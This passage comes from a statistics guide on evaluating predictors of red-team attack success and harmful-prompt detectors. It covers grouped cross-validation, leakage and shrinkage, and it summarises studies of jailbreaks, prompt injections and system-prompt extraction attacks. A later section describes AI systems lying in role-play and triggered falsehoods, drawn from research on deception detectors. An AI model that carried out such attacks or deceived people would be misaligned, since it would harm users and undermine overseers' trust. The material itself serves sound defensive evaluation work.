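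The lookup predictor benefits from leakage, meaning that information about the test rows reaches a predictor during training. Selecting inputs on the full dataset, as in the last section, is another form of leakage. Leakage through a shared source is easier to overlook because no row appears in both the training and test sets. Qiu's first analysis had this problem because versions of the same question appeared in both the pilot and the test data.

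### Which rows should stay together?

The team should hold out whatever will be new when someone uses the predictor. For the invented dataset, that depends on the intended use:

| The predictor will be used on | Hold out | Units available for testing |
|---|---|---|
| new requests in the 12 known templates | single rows | 240 |
| templates that nobody has written yet | whole templates | 12 |
| templates in a new language | all templates in one language | as many as there are languages |
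| other AI systems | whole AI systems | 1, so no test is possible |

Random folds are the right choice for the first use. A filter for known templates will have past results from every template it meets, so 0.139 is a fair estimate of its error. The other uses need grouped cross-validation:

1. Label each row with its group, which here is its template.
2. Assign whole groups to folds. The team could make six folds of two templates, each with one role-play template and one other.
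3. Fit the predictor on five folds, test it on the sixth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set.
4. If the team also selects inputs or tunes settings, divide the rows by template in the inner folds too.

The last step, grouping the inner folds, is easy to forget. If those folds are random, tuning favours the settings that most help the predictor recognise templates. The grouped outer folds would still give a valid score, but for a badly chosen predictor.

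In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) used grouped folds to train small classifiers that judge whether an AI system's response is harmful. They sent 9,968 prompts to various combinations of 16 AI systems and several attack techniques, and collected 563,216 responses, or about 57 per prompt. With random folds, a classifier could have learned which questions tend to produce harmful answers and then been tested on the same questions, answered by a different AI system. They therefore put all responses to a question in the same fold and kept the share of harmful responses similar across folds.

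### How much difference can grouping make?

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared grouped and random splits for predictors of whether an AI system's answer is right. It used ScientistQA, a set of questions that ask the system which of two scientists fits a description. The same scientist can appear in several questions.

They measured performance with the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen positive row (here, a right answer) higher than a randomly chosen negative row, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive row scores higher than every negative one.

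One of the predictors uses, among other inputs, how the AI system's preference between the two answers changes when the researchers blank out parts of the question. The other is a small neural network that uses only the AI system's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Questions | Predictor | Grouped by person | Random split |
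|---|---|---|---|
| Those where the AI system knew the relevant facts | Blanking out words | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Those where the AI system knew the relevant facts | Activations only | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| All | Blanking out words | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| All | Activations only | 0.626 | 0.808 |

On the first set of questions, the two predictors score almost the same with random splits but differ by 14 points when the splits are grouped by person. Activations contain a lot of information about who a question is about, so the second predictor could have learned that the AI system tends to be wrong about certain people.

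The comparison has some flaws. The paper's text gives slightly different grouped results for the activation predictor, 0.730 and 0.646. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that the evaluation method differs, with the grouped figures coming from cross-validation and the random ones from separate held-out splits. But the random splits used no more training data than the grouped ones, so a larger training set can't explain their higher scores.

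### Grouping without a record of sources

If nobody has recorded which rows share a source, the team can measure the similarity of every pair of prompts, for instance with embeddings, and link each pair above some threshold. Rows connected by a chain of links go into one group. If prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into the same group even if A and C look different.

Variants of the same prompt end up on both sides of the split if the grouping threshold is too strict, while a threshold that is too loose lets chains of related samples join most of the dataset into one group, leaving little to test on. Trying several thresholds helps because if the predictor's score keeps falling as the groups get larger, its scores with smaller groups probably depended on near-duplicates.

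Similarity is still a poor substitute for a record, as the two versions of KinyaMed's fever sentence showed.

### Holding out two things at once

The invented team used each request in only one template, so leaving out a template also leaves out its requests. Red teams often put the same requests into every template. A test on new templates would then reuse training requests, and a test on new requests would reuse training templates.

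Suppose the team had put the same 20 requests into all 12 templates and then held out three templates and five requests. The remaining nine templates and 15 requests would give 135 training rows, and only 15 rows would combine a new template with a new request. The other 90 rows, which have one new part and one familiar part, can't go into the training set, but they provide two extra tests of 45 rows each, one for new templates and one for new requests.

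Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, used this design for attacks that try to make an AI system reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. They had 212 system prompts and a pool of 83 attack templates, and held out 30% of each. A simple predictor used how probable the AI system found the last 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of the input. Their main method adds the sentence "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the input and uses how probable the AI system finds each token of that sentence. On Llama-3.1-8B the AUCs were:

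| Test rows | Last 20 tokens | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Known system prompts, known attacks | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| New system prompts, known attacks | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| Known system prompts, new attacks | 0.611 | 0.977 |
| New system prompts, new attacks | 0.624 | 0.975 |

If Zhang and colleagues had grouped the rows by system prompt alone, the simple predictor would have looked excellent, because it relies on the wording of known attacks. It did worse on new attacks for all 11 AI systems they tested for this kind of attack. Its AUC was at least 0.954 on every system for known combinations, but for new attacks it ranged from 0.557, little better than guessing, to 0.903.

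### Leaving out a whole dataset

The new attacks in that test still came from the same two published collections as the known ones. Attacks in one collection may share a style, a format or an author, so a stricter test leaves an entire collection out of training.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for predictors that flag malicious prompts. The 18 combined datasets contained about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples included plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. The predictor was a logistic regression on an AI system's activations as it read the prompt.

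In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, each dataset in turn serves as the test set for a predictor fitted to all the others. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for this evaluation, which left 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. This means the predictor scored a malicious prompt below a benign one in 0.4% of pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second. The AUC was still 0.997 on official test sets from six of the datasets, because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

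He found similar gaps on three other AI systems:

| AI system | Five-fold AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC | Gap as reported (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.)

Individual datasets varied widely around the average. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the predictor's accuracy on a set of password-extraction attempts fell from 99.5% on the official test set to 79.4% when none of the dataset had been used in training. For another collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, and for a third, only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Results on one AI system were also a poor guide to results on another. In InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in tool outputs, the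 predictor caught 98.9% of the attacks with activations from Llama-3.1-8B but none with activations from Qwen-3.5-2B.

### Did the predictor recognise the datasets?

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time using features extracted from the activations, and 89.1% using the activations themselves. A random guess would be right 5.6% of the time.

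The dataset a prompt came from is a strong predictor of whether it is malicious, because six of the 17 merged datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. Fomin lists each dataset's size and proportion of malicious prompts, and from these figures we can calculate that a predictor using only the source dataset would have an AUC of 0.974. An AUC of 0.996 under random folds is therefore weak evidence that a predictor can detect attacks.

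This doesn't prove that the predictor relied on dataset identity. When Fomin removed 14 features whose weights depended heavily on particular datasets, the predictor's performance hardly changed, and he doesn't claim that such features cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which would make it hard to remove one without the other.

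Fomin tried seven remedies, including that removal, and none closed the gap. Training the predictor so that its internal representation would not reveal the dataset raised average performance by 0.4 points. Four ways of weighting some rows more than others changed it by −1.0 to 0 points. The best result, an increase of 0.7 points, came from deleting dataset-dependent features on Gemma-3-27B. These changes appear to be in accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUC. But accuracy on four of the six datasets with official test sets had dropped by 16 to 26 points, so the remedies recovered very little. Fomin tuned them only moderately, and a better method may exist.

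### Is leaving out a whole dataset too strict?

A smaller training set doesn't explain the lower score under leave-one-dataset-out. The largest dataset has 15,000 samples, so holding out any one dataset leaves at least 86% of the data for training, compared with 80% in five-fold cross-validation.

Random folds estimate performance on more prompts from the same 18 datasets, while leaving out a dataset estimates performance on a new one. The first estimate is the relevant one if a company's future traffic will resemble the datasets it already has. But people who build filters for malicious prompts usually want to catch attacks from sources they haven't seen, so the second estimate is more relevant to them.

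A more serious concern is that the gap might come from Fomin's inclusion of single-class datasets, since real traffic sources are rarely entirely malicious or entirely benign. He checked this by restricting the comparison to datasets that contain both classes. On five of them, the gap averaged 12.5 points and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. (Including a sixth, which is 95% malicious, would raise the average to 41.1.) Recognizing which dataset a sample came from helps a classifier more when that dataset has only one class, but the gap doesn't depend on single-class datasets.

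Leaving out a dataset can also remove every example of one kind of attack. For example, all the password-extraction attempts were in the merged dataset, so leaving it out tested the predictor on a new kind of attack as well as a new source. Fomin measured how much this matters by leaving out whole categories. Accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when the predictor had seen no other dataset of such requests, but it fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% for jailbreaks and from 62.3% to 61.6% for prompt injections. The small drops in the last two categories suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the new source itself.

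The AUC of 0.912 may still be somewhat too low, because Fomin pooled the scores from 17 predictors before calculating it, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The invented dataset shows how much pooling can lower an AUC. When the team leaves out a template with many successes, the average of the remaining rows falls slightly, so a predictor that forecasts this average gives the most successful templates the lowest scores. Its pooled AUC is 0.20, although it ignores the inputs and should get 0.5. It is better to calculate the AUC within each held-out group and average the results, but this is impossible for a group with only one class. For the six mixed datasets, Fomin's AUCs within a dataset ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. Some of the failures are therefore real and would remain even with a better threshold for flagging prompts.

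Fomin says the method can err in either direction. If the datasets share construction methods, the left-out dataset is easier than real traffic would be. If they are unlike real traffic, the result could be too high or too low. His audit found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. Leaving out a dataset doesn't remove copies of its prompts from the others, so his scores on benign prompts may be slightly too high.

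Some predictors still perform well on data from a new source. Zhang and colleagues also trained their method on one of their two collections of attacks and tested it on the other, where it had an AUC of 0.996. Two text classifiers that they trained and tested the same way had AUCs of 0.927 and 0.961.

### A few groups give a few test results

Grouped cross-validation corrects the bias from leakage, but it also shows how little independent evidence there is. Fomin's 95% interval for the AUC of 0.912 is narrow, from 0.911 to 0.915, because the formula treats all 105,034 prompts as independent. But he has only 17 results to support a claim about new datasets. The accuracies range from 42.8% to 99.6% with an average of 80.6%, and their spread gives a margin of error of about ±8 points. Even that margin is optimistic, because it treats the 17 datasets as a random sample of all possible datasets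 and ignores the correlation between cross-validation errors that comes from overlapping training sets.

The invented team has 12 results. Its grouped error of 0.167 has a margin of about ±0.08, and the template with 14 successes accounts for a quarter of the total error. If the team hadn't written that template, its estimate would have been quite different. Repeating the procedure with new folds wouldn't change that.

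Testing two predictors on the same held-out templates gives a more precise comparison than testing them on different ones, just as shared prompts help when comparing AI systems. If one predictor has the lower error on ten of the 12 templates, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.04, though this is approximate because the training sets overlap. The team should also report the result for each template, since an average over so few can hide a complete failure on one of them.

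Holding out single requests instead would give 240 test results and a much shorter error bar, but only for the 12 known templates.

### When the labels are missing

A careful split is of little use if the labels don't measure what the predictor is meant to detect. Jeon and colleagues tested their finished classifiers on 42,899 responses to prompts from two benchmarks kept entirely out of training. But the labels described only the prompts, so a refusal of a harmful request had the same label as an answer that complied. A classifier could do well on this test by recognising harmful requests, even if it couldn't tell whether a response was harmful.

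In that case, people could read the responses and label them. Labeling is harder for strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Testing a detector for it requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field doesn't have enough of them. Whether a false statement is strategic deception depends on what the AI system believes and what it is trying to do, and both are often unclear from a transcript.

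Some false statements are more like reflexes than lies. An AI system trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice has probably learned a response to a trigger and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Other false statements may be role-play. In one prompt from MASK, a published honesty test, the AI system plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in reply, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. Prompts can also change what an AI system appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI system, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, so its false statements about its identity may not have been lies.

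Suppose a team trains a detector on triggered falsehoods and tests it on role-played lies, with no shared prompts or scenarios. This is a demanding split by the standards of this section, but if neither set contains strategic deception, neither a high nor a low score shows whether the detector would recognise it. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic ones, but they argue that nobody can check this without examples of strategic deception.

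Labels could come from an AI system's written reasoning, in which it sometimes states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this useful but incomplete. These labels would count unstated deception as honest, so a test based on them couldn't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of openly stated plans to deceive. Smith and colleagues also suggest changing the situation and observing whether the behaviour changes. For example, if an AI system stops making a false claim once the listener clearly doesn't believe it, that is some evidence that it was trying to influence the listener's beliefs. Such experiments take work for every scenario, so the first well-labelled datasets of strategic deception will probably be small.

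## What does regularisation gain when samples are few?

Grouped cross-validation can reveal that a predictor fails on new templates, but it doesn't improve the predictor. Regularisation can reduce some kinds of error by adding a penalty or a prior that pulls estimates towards simpler values, such as no effect for an input or no difference between one template and the others. This makes the estimates slightly wrong on average, but they vary much less from one dataset to the next.

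### Accepting bias to reduce variance

Suppose b is an unbiased estimate of a true effect β, with variance v, and the team multiplies it by a factor c between 0 and 1. The mean squared error is then

error = c²v + (1 − c)²β²

The first part is variance and the second is squared bias. The error is smallest when c = β²/(β² + v), which is close to 1 for a large effect measured precisely and close to 0 for a small effect measured with a lot of noise.

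In the invented dataset, the 10-point gap between role-play templates and the rest has a standard error of 11.4 points. If the true gap is also 10 points, the best shrinkage factor is 0.43, and multiplying the estimate by it cuts the typical (root mean squared) error from 11.4 to 7.5 points. With the same factor, the typical error would be 5.0 points if the true gap were zero but 17.7 if it were 30. The shrunken estimate has a lower typical error than the raw one as long as the true gap is below about 18 points. But the best factor depends on the true gap, which the team is trying to estimate.

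### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Ordinary linear regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. Three common methods add a penalty to that sum:

- ridge: Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σβ²
- lasso: Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ|β|
- elastic net: Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ₁ Σ|β| + λ₂ Σβ²

Here y is the outcome, ŷ is the forecast, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary regression. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts add the same penalties to logistic regression, which forecasts the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). They usually standardise the inputs first, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise the penalty on prompt length would depend on whether the team measured it in words or characters.

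If the standardised inputs are also uncorrelated, each coefficient has its own solution. Apart from a constant, the ridge criterion for one coefficient is n(β − b)² + λβ², where b is the ordinary estimate and n is the number of rows. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = b × n/(n + λ)

Ridge therefore multiplies every coefficient by the same factor and never makes one exactly zero. Lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/(2n) and stops if it gets there, which drops the input from the predictor. Elastic net subtracts λ₁/(2n) in the same way and then multiplies by n/(n + λ₂). With 60 rows:

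| Ordinary estimate | Ridge, λ = 20 | Lasso, λ = 6 | Elastic net, λ₁ = 6 and λ₂ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.0375 |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge suits a team that expects many inputs to each have a small effect, while lasso suits one that expects only a few inputs to have any effect.

### Inputs that never go with a success

For some datasets, ordinary logistic regression has no finite best-fitting coefficients. Suppose the template with no successes in 20 attempts is the only one written in Finnish, while the other 11 templates have 48 successes in 220. The best-fitting forecast for Finnish is 0%, which has log-odds of minus infinity. Lowering the Finnish coefficient always improves the fit slightly, so the software stops at an arbitrary large negative value and reports an enormous standard error. Statisticians call this separation. It is perfect if the inputs divide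 all the successes from all the failures, but a one-sided split like this one is enough to cause the problem.

Rare successes make separation likely even when the inputs are irrelevant. If five of 100 attacks succeed and 30 of the 100 share an irrelevant feature, there is a 16% chance that none of the five successes has it. With ten independent features of this kind, there is an 83% chance that at least one is absent from all five successes.

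David Firth proposed a remedy in 1993. His method maximises

log-likelihood + ½ ln |I(β)|

where |I(β)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. Forecasts very close to 0% or 100% make this determinant tiny, so the second term stops any coefficient from running off to infinity. When the only input is a comparison of two groups, Firth's method is the same as adding half a success and half a failure to each group. A weak prior works too. For instance, the team could assume before seeing the data that the coefficient comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, which is a ridge penalty in another form.

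| Method | Finnish coefficient | Forecast for Finnish attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | minus infinity | 0% |
| Firth's penalty | −2.4 | 2.4% |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2.5 | −2.6 | 2.1% |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | −1.3 | 6.6% |

All three remedies give usable numbers, but the forecast is three times as high under one prior as under the other, and the team can't tell from 20 failures on one template which prior is right. The team should choose the prior before looking at the outcomes and also report the results under another reasonable prior. Firth's penalty also pulls the average forecast towards 50%. With no inputs and five successes in 100 rows, it forecasts 5.4% rather than the observed 5%. Analysts can correct the constant term afterwards, as *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* does in its simulations.

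### Partial pooling

Regularisation can also pull the estimates for different clusters towards each other. A team estimating each template's success rate could use only that template's rows (no pooling) or give every template the overall rate (complete pooling). Partial pooling weights the two according to how much data each template has and how much templates differ.

With yes-or-no outcomes, a convenient way to do this is to assume that the templates' true rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation it implies is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The invented dataset has a mean of 20% and a ρ of about 0.2, which gives a = 0.8 and b = 3.2. For a template with s successes in m attempts, the pooled estimate is

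(s + 0.8)/(m + 4)

This is equivalent to adding four attempts, with 0.8 of a success among them, to each template's data. The template's own rate gets a weight of m/(m + 4), the same as the ridge factor with λ = 4.

| Successes | Raw rate | Weight on own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 0.83 | 36.7% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.83 | 61.7% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0.83 | 3.3% |
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.33 | 46.7% |

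Two attempts are too few to justify forecasting a 100% success rate for a template that succeeded both times, and pooling lowers the forecast to 46.7%. That is still higher than the forecast for the template with eight successes in 20 attempts, but its standard deviation is 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for the other template.

If the prior is right, pooling multiplies the average squared error of the template rates by m/(m + 4), where m is the number of attempts per template. This cuts the error by 67% with two attempts but by only 17% with 20. Pooling improves forecasts of single attacks even less, because most of their error is noise that no predictor can remove. In leave-one-out cross-validation on the invented dataset, pooling lowers the lookup predictor's error from 0.139 to 0.137.

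Pooling can lower the average error across templates while increasing the error for the template that matters most. If a new template has a true success rate of 90% and the team tries it twice, the pooled estimate will average 43%. A red team looking for the most dangerous attack should treat a high raw rate on a few attempts as a reason to test that template more, whatever the pooled estimate is.

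### An early test on benchmarks

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested partial pooling against a known answer. They wanted the accuracy of an AI system on each topic within a benchmark when some topics have very few questions. Their method is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the data:

estimate = [A/(σ² + A)] × raw accuracy + [σ²/(σ² + A)] × regression forecast

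where σ² is the sampling variance of the topic's raw accuracy and A measures how far true accuracies typically lie from the regression's forecasts. The regression uses information about the topic and the AI system, so topics move towards a forecast made for them rather than a single overall average.

They took large benchmarks, drew small samples from them 1,000 times, and compared each estimate with the accuracy on the full benchmark. The tests covered four small open-weight AI systems from 2023 and 2024. On multiple-choice questions, the empirical Bayes estimates had a mean squared error 30% lower on average than the raw accuracies and 20% lower than the regression alone. When they gave every topic the same number of questions, the errors relative to the raw accuracies were:

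| Questions per topic | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The regression's bias stays roughly constant while the raw accuracy becomes a better estimate with more questions, so the regression soon becomes the less accurate of the two. Empirical Bayes usually keeps a modest advantage because it gives more weight to the raw accuracy as σ² falls. On BIG-bench tasks that require an exact answer, however, its error was 1.6 times that of the raw accuracies, which were already very precise.

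Fogliato and colleagues had between 40 and more than 200 groups from which to estimate A, and a red team with 12 templates has far fewer. They also warn that their intervals have the right coverage only on average across groups, so the interval for one particular topic can be too narrow. As an example of how to estimate σ², they give Z(1 − Z)/n, where Z is the raw accuracy, but this is zero for two successes out of two. The formula would then put all the weight on the raw rate of 100%, in the case where pooling should help most. The Beta version avoids this problem.

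### Hierarchical Bayesian methods

Evaluation results often have several levels, with attempts inside tasks and tasks inside subject areas. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of Gemini as a tutor, used hierarchical regressions because the same people had tested and rated each system several times. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The framework partially pools results at every level at once and estimates the spread at each level together with the model's other parameters.

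One of their examples uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, an AI system either always succeeded or always failed, as happens when ρ is high. A regression that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, fitted the results better than one without task-specific rates.

Luettgau and colleagues claim that the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their examples don't test this, because the smallest set of questions has 257 and the GAIA data contain 11,650 attempts in total. They also don't compare their estimates with a known truth, whereas Fogliato and colleagues did.

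With so little data, the priors would also matter a lot. In the first two examples, the prior puts the typical spread between subject areas at about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or 2.5 percentage points around a score of 50%. Thousands of questions easily outweigh this prior, so the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are still far apart, at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. But if the spread really were 0.1, the estimate for a subject area with 20 questions and a score near 50% would put only about 5% of its weight on that area's own result. In the invented red-team dataset, the spread between templates is about 1.6 on this scale, so copying that prior would erase most of the real differences. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what the priors imply before fitting anything, which would catch the problem.

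The rule that two AI systems are equivalent when one system's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's is harder to defend for small datasets. For a template that succeeded in two of two attempts, the pooled estimate has an interval of about 12% to 83%, which contains the interval of 19% to 56% for a template that succeeded in eight of 20. Under this rule, the two templates count as equally effective, even though the team has tested the first only twice. A sounder approach is to state in advance how small a difference would count as negligible and check whether the interval for the difference stays within that limit.

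Other recent work uses simpler or narrower versions of the same idea. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces the Beta prior with a Dirichlet prior, which regularises estimates for graded outcomes such as "refused", "partly complied" and "complied", and still gives closed-form answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical regression to check whether stopping an evaluation early would have led to different conclusions from the full run of 2,000 trials.

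### Random effects for prompts and raters

Mixed-effects regressions (the mixed models mentioned earlier) combine ordinary coefficients for inputs, such as which AI system responded, with partial pooling of clusters. Each cluster gets its own shift in the log-odds, called a random intercept. These shifts are assumed to come from a normal distribution with an estimated variance.

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, used a regression to analyse an exercise in which 26 red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half text only and half combining text with images. Four AI systems produced 2,904 responses, and 17 raters made 47,408 judgements of them. The regression had random intercepts for prompts and for participants. According to the main text, the participants were the raters.

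| Random intercept | Variance | Standard deviation | Effect of one standard deviation on a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3.67 | 1.92 | 3.5% to 63% |
| Participant | 0.43 | 0.66 | 11% to 33% |

The choice of prompt therefore mattered far more than the choice of rater. The team would learn much less from a replication with new raters and the same prompts than from one with new prompts.

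The random intercepts also change the standard errors of the other inputs. Every prompt went to all four AI systems, so the regression can compare systems within a prompt, and the system coefficients have standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08. The attack strategy and the type of harm don't vary within a prompt, and their coefficients, along with those for how the attacker combined text and image, have standard errors of 0.27 to 0.80. Without random intercepts for prompts, the regression would have treated tens of thousands of ratings as independent evidence about strategies that the red-teamers tried on a few dozen to 254 prompts each.

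However, the regression has no random intercept for the response, even though each response received about 16 ratings. If a response is unusually harmful for its prompt and system, all 16 raters will tend to notice, and the regression treats their ratings as independent evidence. Agreement between raters was high, so the standard errors for AI systems could be up to four times too small. With corrected standard errors, the gap between Pixtral 12B and GPT-4o, more than 4 on the log-odds scale, would still be clearly distinguishable from zero, but the gap of 0.28 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multimodal prompts might not be.

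### The penalty is an estimate too

Medical statisticians have argued for years about regularisation in small datasets, because models that predict disease often rely on data from a few hundred patients. Several papers recommended penalties for such datasets, and one suggested that, with care, as few as 2.5 outcome events per input could be enough. Ben Van Calster and colleagues took the opposing view in a 2020 simulation study, *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*.

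Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, explain why. Someone has to choose the strength of the penalty, usually by cross-validation or the bootstrap on the same small dataset, and that choice is itself a noisy estimate. They demonstrated this with the simplest method, which fits an ordinary regression and multiplies all its coefficients by one factor, S. They estimated S from 1,000 bootstrap samples for predictors of blood pressure in two groups of patients and of lung function in children:

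| Predictor | People | Variance explained in full dataset | S | 95% interval for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, low-risk patients | 262 | 23% | 0.94 | 0.77 to 1.18 |
| Same, smaller sample | 100 | | 0.82 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Same, smaller sample | 50 | | 0.78 | 0.43 to 1.21 |
| Blood pressure, high-risk patients | 253 | 56% | 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.10 |
| Lung function | 654 | 81% | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

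With 50 low-risk patients, the data were compatible with more than halving every coefficient and also with enlarging them all. Moving the shrinkage factor S from the bottom of its interval to the top changed the predicted blood pressure of ten patients by more than 10 mmHg. For lung function, the interval was only about 0.9 to 1.1 even with 20 children, but that model hardly needed shrinking. The penalty is therefore least reliable when it is most needed. Models that predict yes-or-no outcomes tend to need more shrinkage and have less certain estimates of it, because the measure of explained variance that Riley and colleagues use can't reach 100% for them.

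The invented red-team dataset has the same problem. A textbook interval for ρ from its 12 templates runs from about 0.08 to 0.44, and is only rough because the formula assumes normally distributed data. Moving ρ from the lower limit to the upper raises the pooled estimate only from 33% to 39% for the template with eight successes in 20 attempts, but from 32% to 69% for the template with two successes in two attempts.

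This doesn't mean that a team should go without a penalty. Riley and colleagues accept that penalties improve predictions on average over many datasets, but object that this doesn't guarantee an improvement on the one dataset a team has. Van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025), in *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, trace much of the criticism to default settings, in which ridge or lasso applies a single cross-validated penalty to every input. They looked at alternatives, including a ridge regression with a separate penalty for the input of main interest. In the main test, described in the 2023 preprint, *Think before you shrink*, they divided a study of 21,570 people into datasets of 50 or 200 and predicted blood pressure from 12 inputs.

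Averaging over bootstrap samples can also make the choice of penalty less erratic. The simulations that included Firth's method tested this approach, but at sample sizes close to those recommended for keeping the necessary shrinkage mild, with S around 0.9. A red team with far fewer samples is often better off using a fixed penalty from earlier exercises, then refitting with a penalty, say, three times as strong to see whether the conclusions change.

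### Tuning with clusters, and lasso's changing choices

If a team does tune the penalty to predict new templates, it needs grouped folds for that step too, because clustering changes how strong the penalty should be. In the uncorrelated case, setting the ridge factor n/(n + λ) equal to the best factor β²/(β² + v) gives

λ = nv/β²

so the right penalty is proportional to the variance of the estimate. Clustering raises the standard error of the role-play gap from 5.1 to 11.4 points, which multiplies its variance, and hence the best λ, by five. If the true gap is 10 points, the best factor is 0.43, but a calculation that treats the rows as independent would give 0.79. Random folds push the team towards the weaker penalty, including when they are the inner folds of nested cross-validation.

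Lasso has the added problem that small changes in the data can change which inputs it keeps. For example, a dataset might have 60 independent rows and ten uncorrelated, standardised inputs, with a noise standard deviation of 1. Five inputs have a true coefficient of 0.2, the other five have a true coefficient of 0, and the penalty removes any input whose ordinary least-squares estimate is below 0.15 in size. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.13, so lasso keeps a given useful input 65% of the time and a given useless one 25% of the time. It selects exactly the right five inputs in only about 3% of datasets.

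Correlated inputs make the selection less stable. If long prompts are nearly always role-play prompts, lasso tends to keep whichever of the two matches the outcomes slightly better in that sample, while ridge divides the effect between them. When prompts are clustered by template, a single template can determine which inputs lasso keeps. Lasso would probably drop role-play if the team had not written the template with 14 successes, which produces nearly all of the gap. The selected inputs can still predict outcomes well, but their selection is weak evidence that they are the ones that matter. Stability selection, which repeats the selection on many subsamples, at least shows how unstable it is.

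### Templates nobody has tried

Shrinkage reduces variance but provides no evidence about clusters missing from the data. Luettgau and colleagues write that pooled estimates let evaluators generalise more confidently to new contexts, including real-world deployment. That holds only if the new contexts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, an assumption that pooling cannot test.

In the invented dataset, little changes even when that assumption is true. With 20 requests per template, the pooled estimate of a known template's success rate has a typical error of 7.3 percentage points. Doubling the requests to 40 lowers this to 5.4. For a new, thirteenth template, the best forecast is the overall rate of 20%, which has a typical error of about 19 points with either number of requests.

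A direct check requires new clusters. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) fitted mixed-effects regressions to the ratings that three AI judges gave to 30 proposals, with a random intercept for each batch in which a judge saw them. It then tested the frozen regressions on 100 new batches, or 3,000 fresh ratings per judge. This test shows how well the regressions predict ratings in new batches, but not how well they would predict ratings of new proposals, because the new batches contained the same 30 proposals in a different order.

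More templates would help the red team estimate the average and the spread, but most of the 19 points comes from real differences between templates. To forecast a new template more accurately, the team would need an input that explains why some templates work and others don't.

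## How can one tell which inputs matter?

To find such an input, the team has to work out which of its candidates matter, and "matter" can mean three things:

- The predictor uses the input, so its forecasts depend on the input's value.
- The input has predictive value, so the best possible predictor does better with it than without it.
- The input has a causal effect, so rewriting an attack to change the input would change its chance of success.

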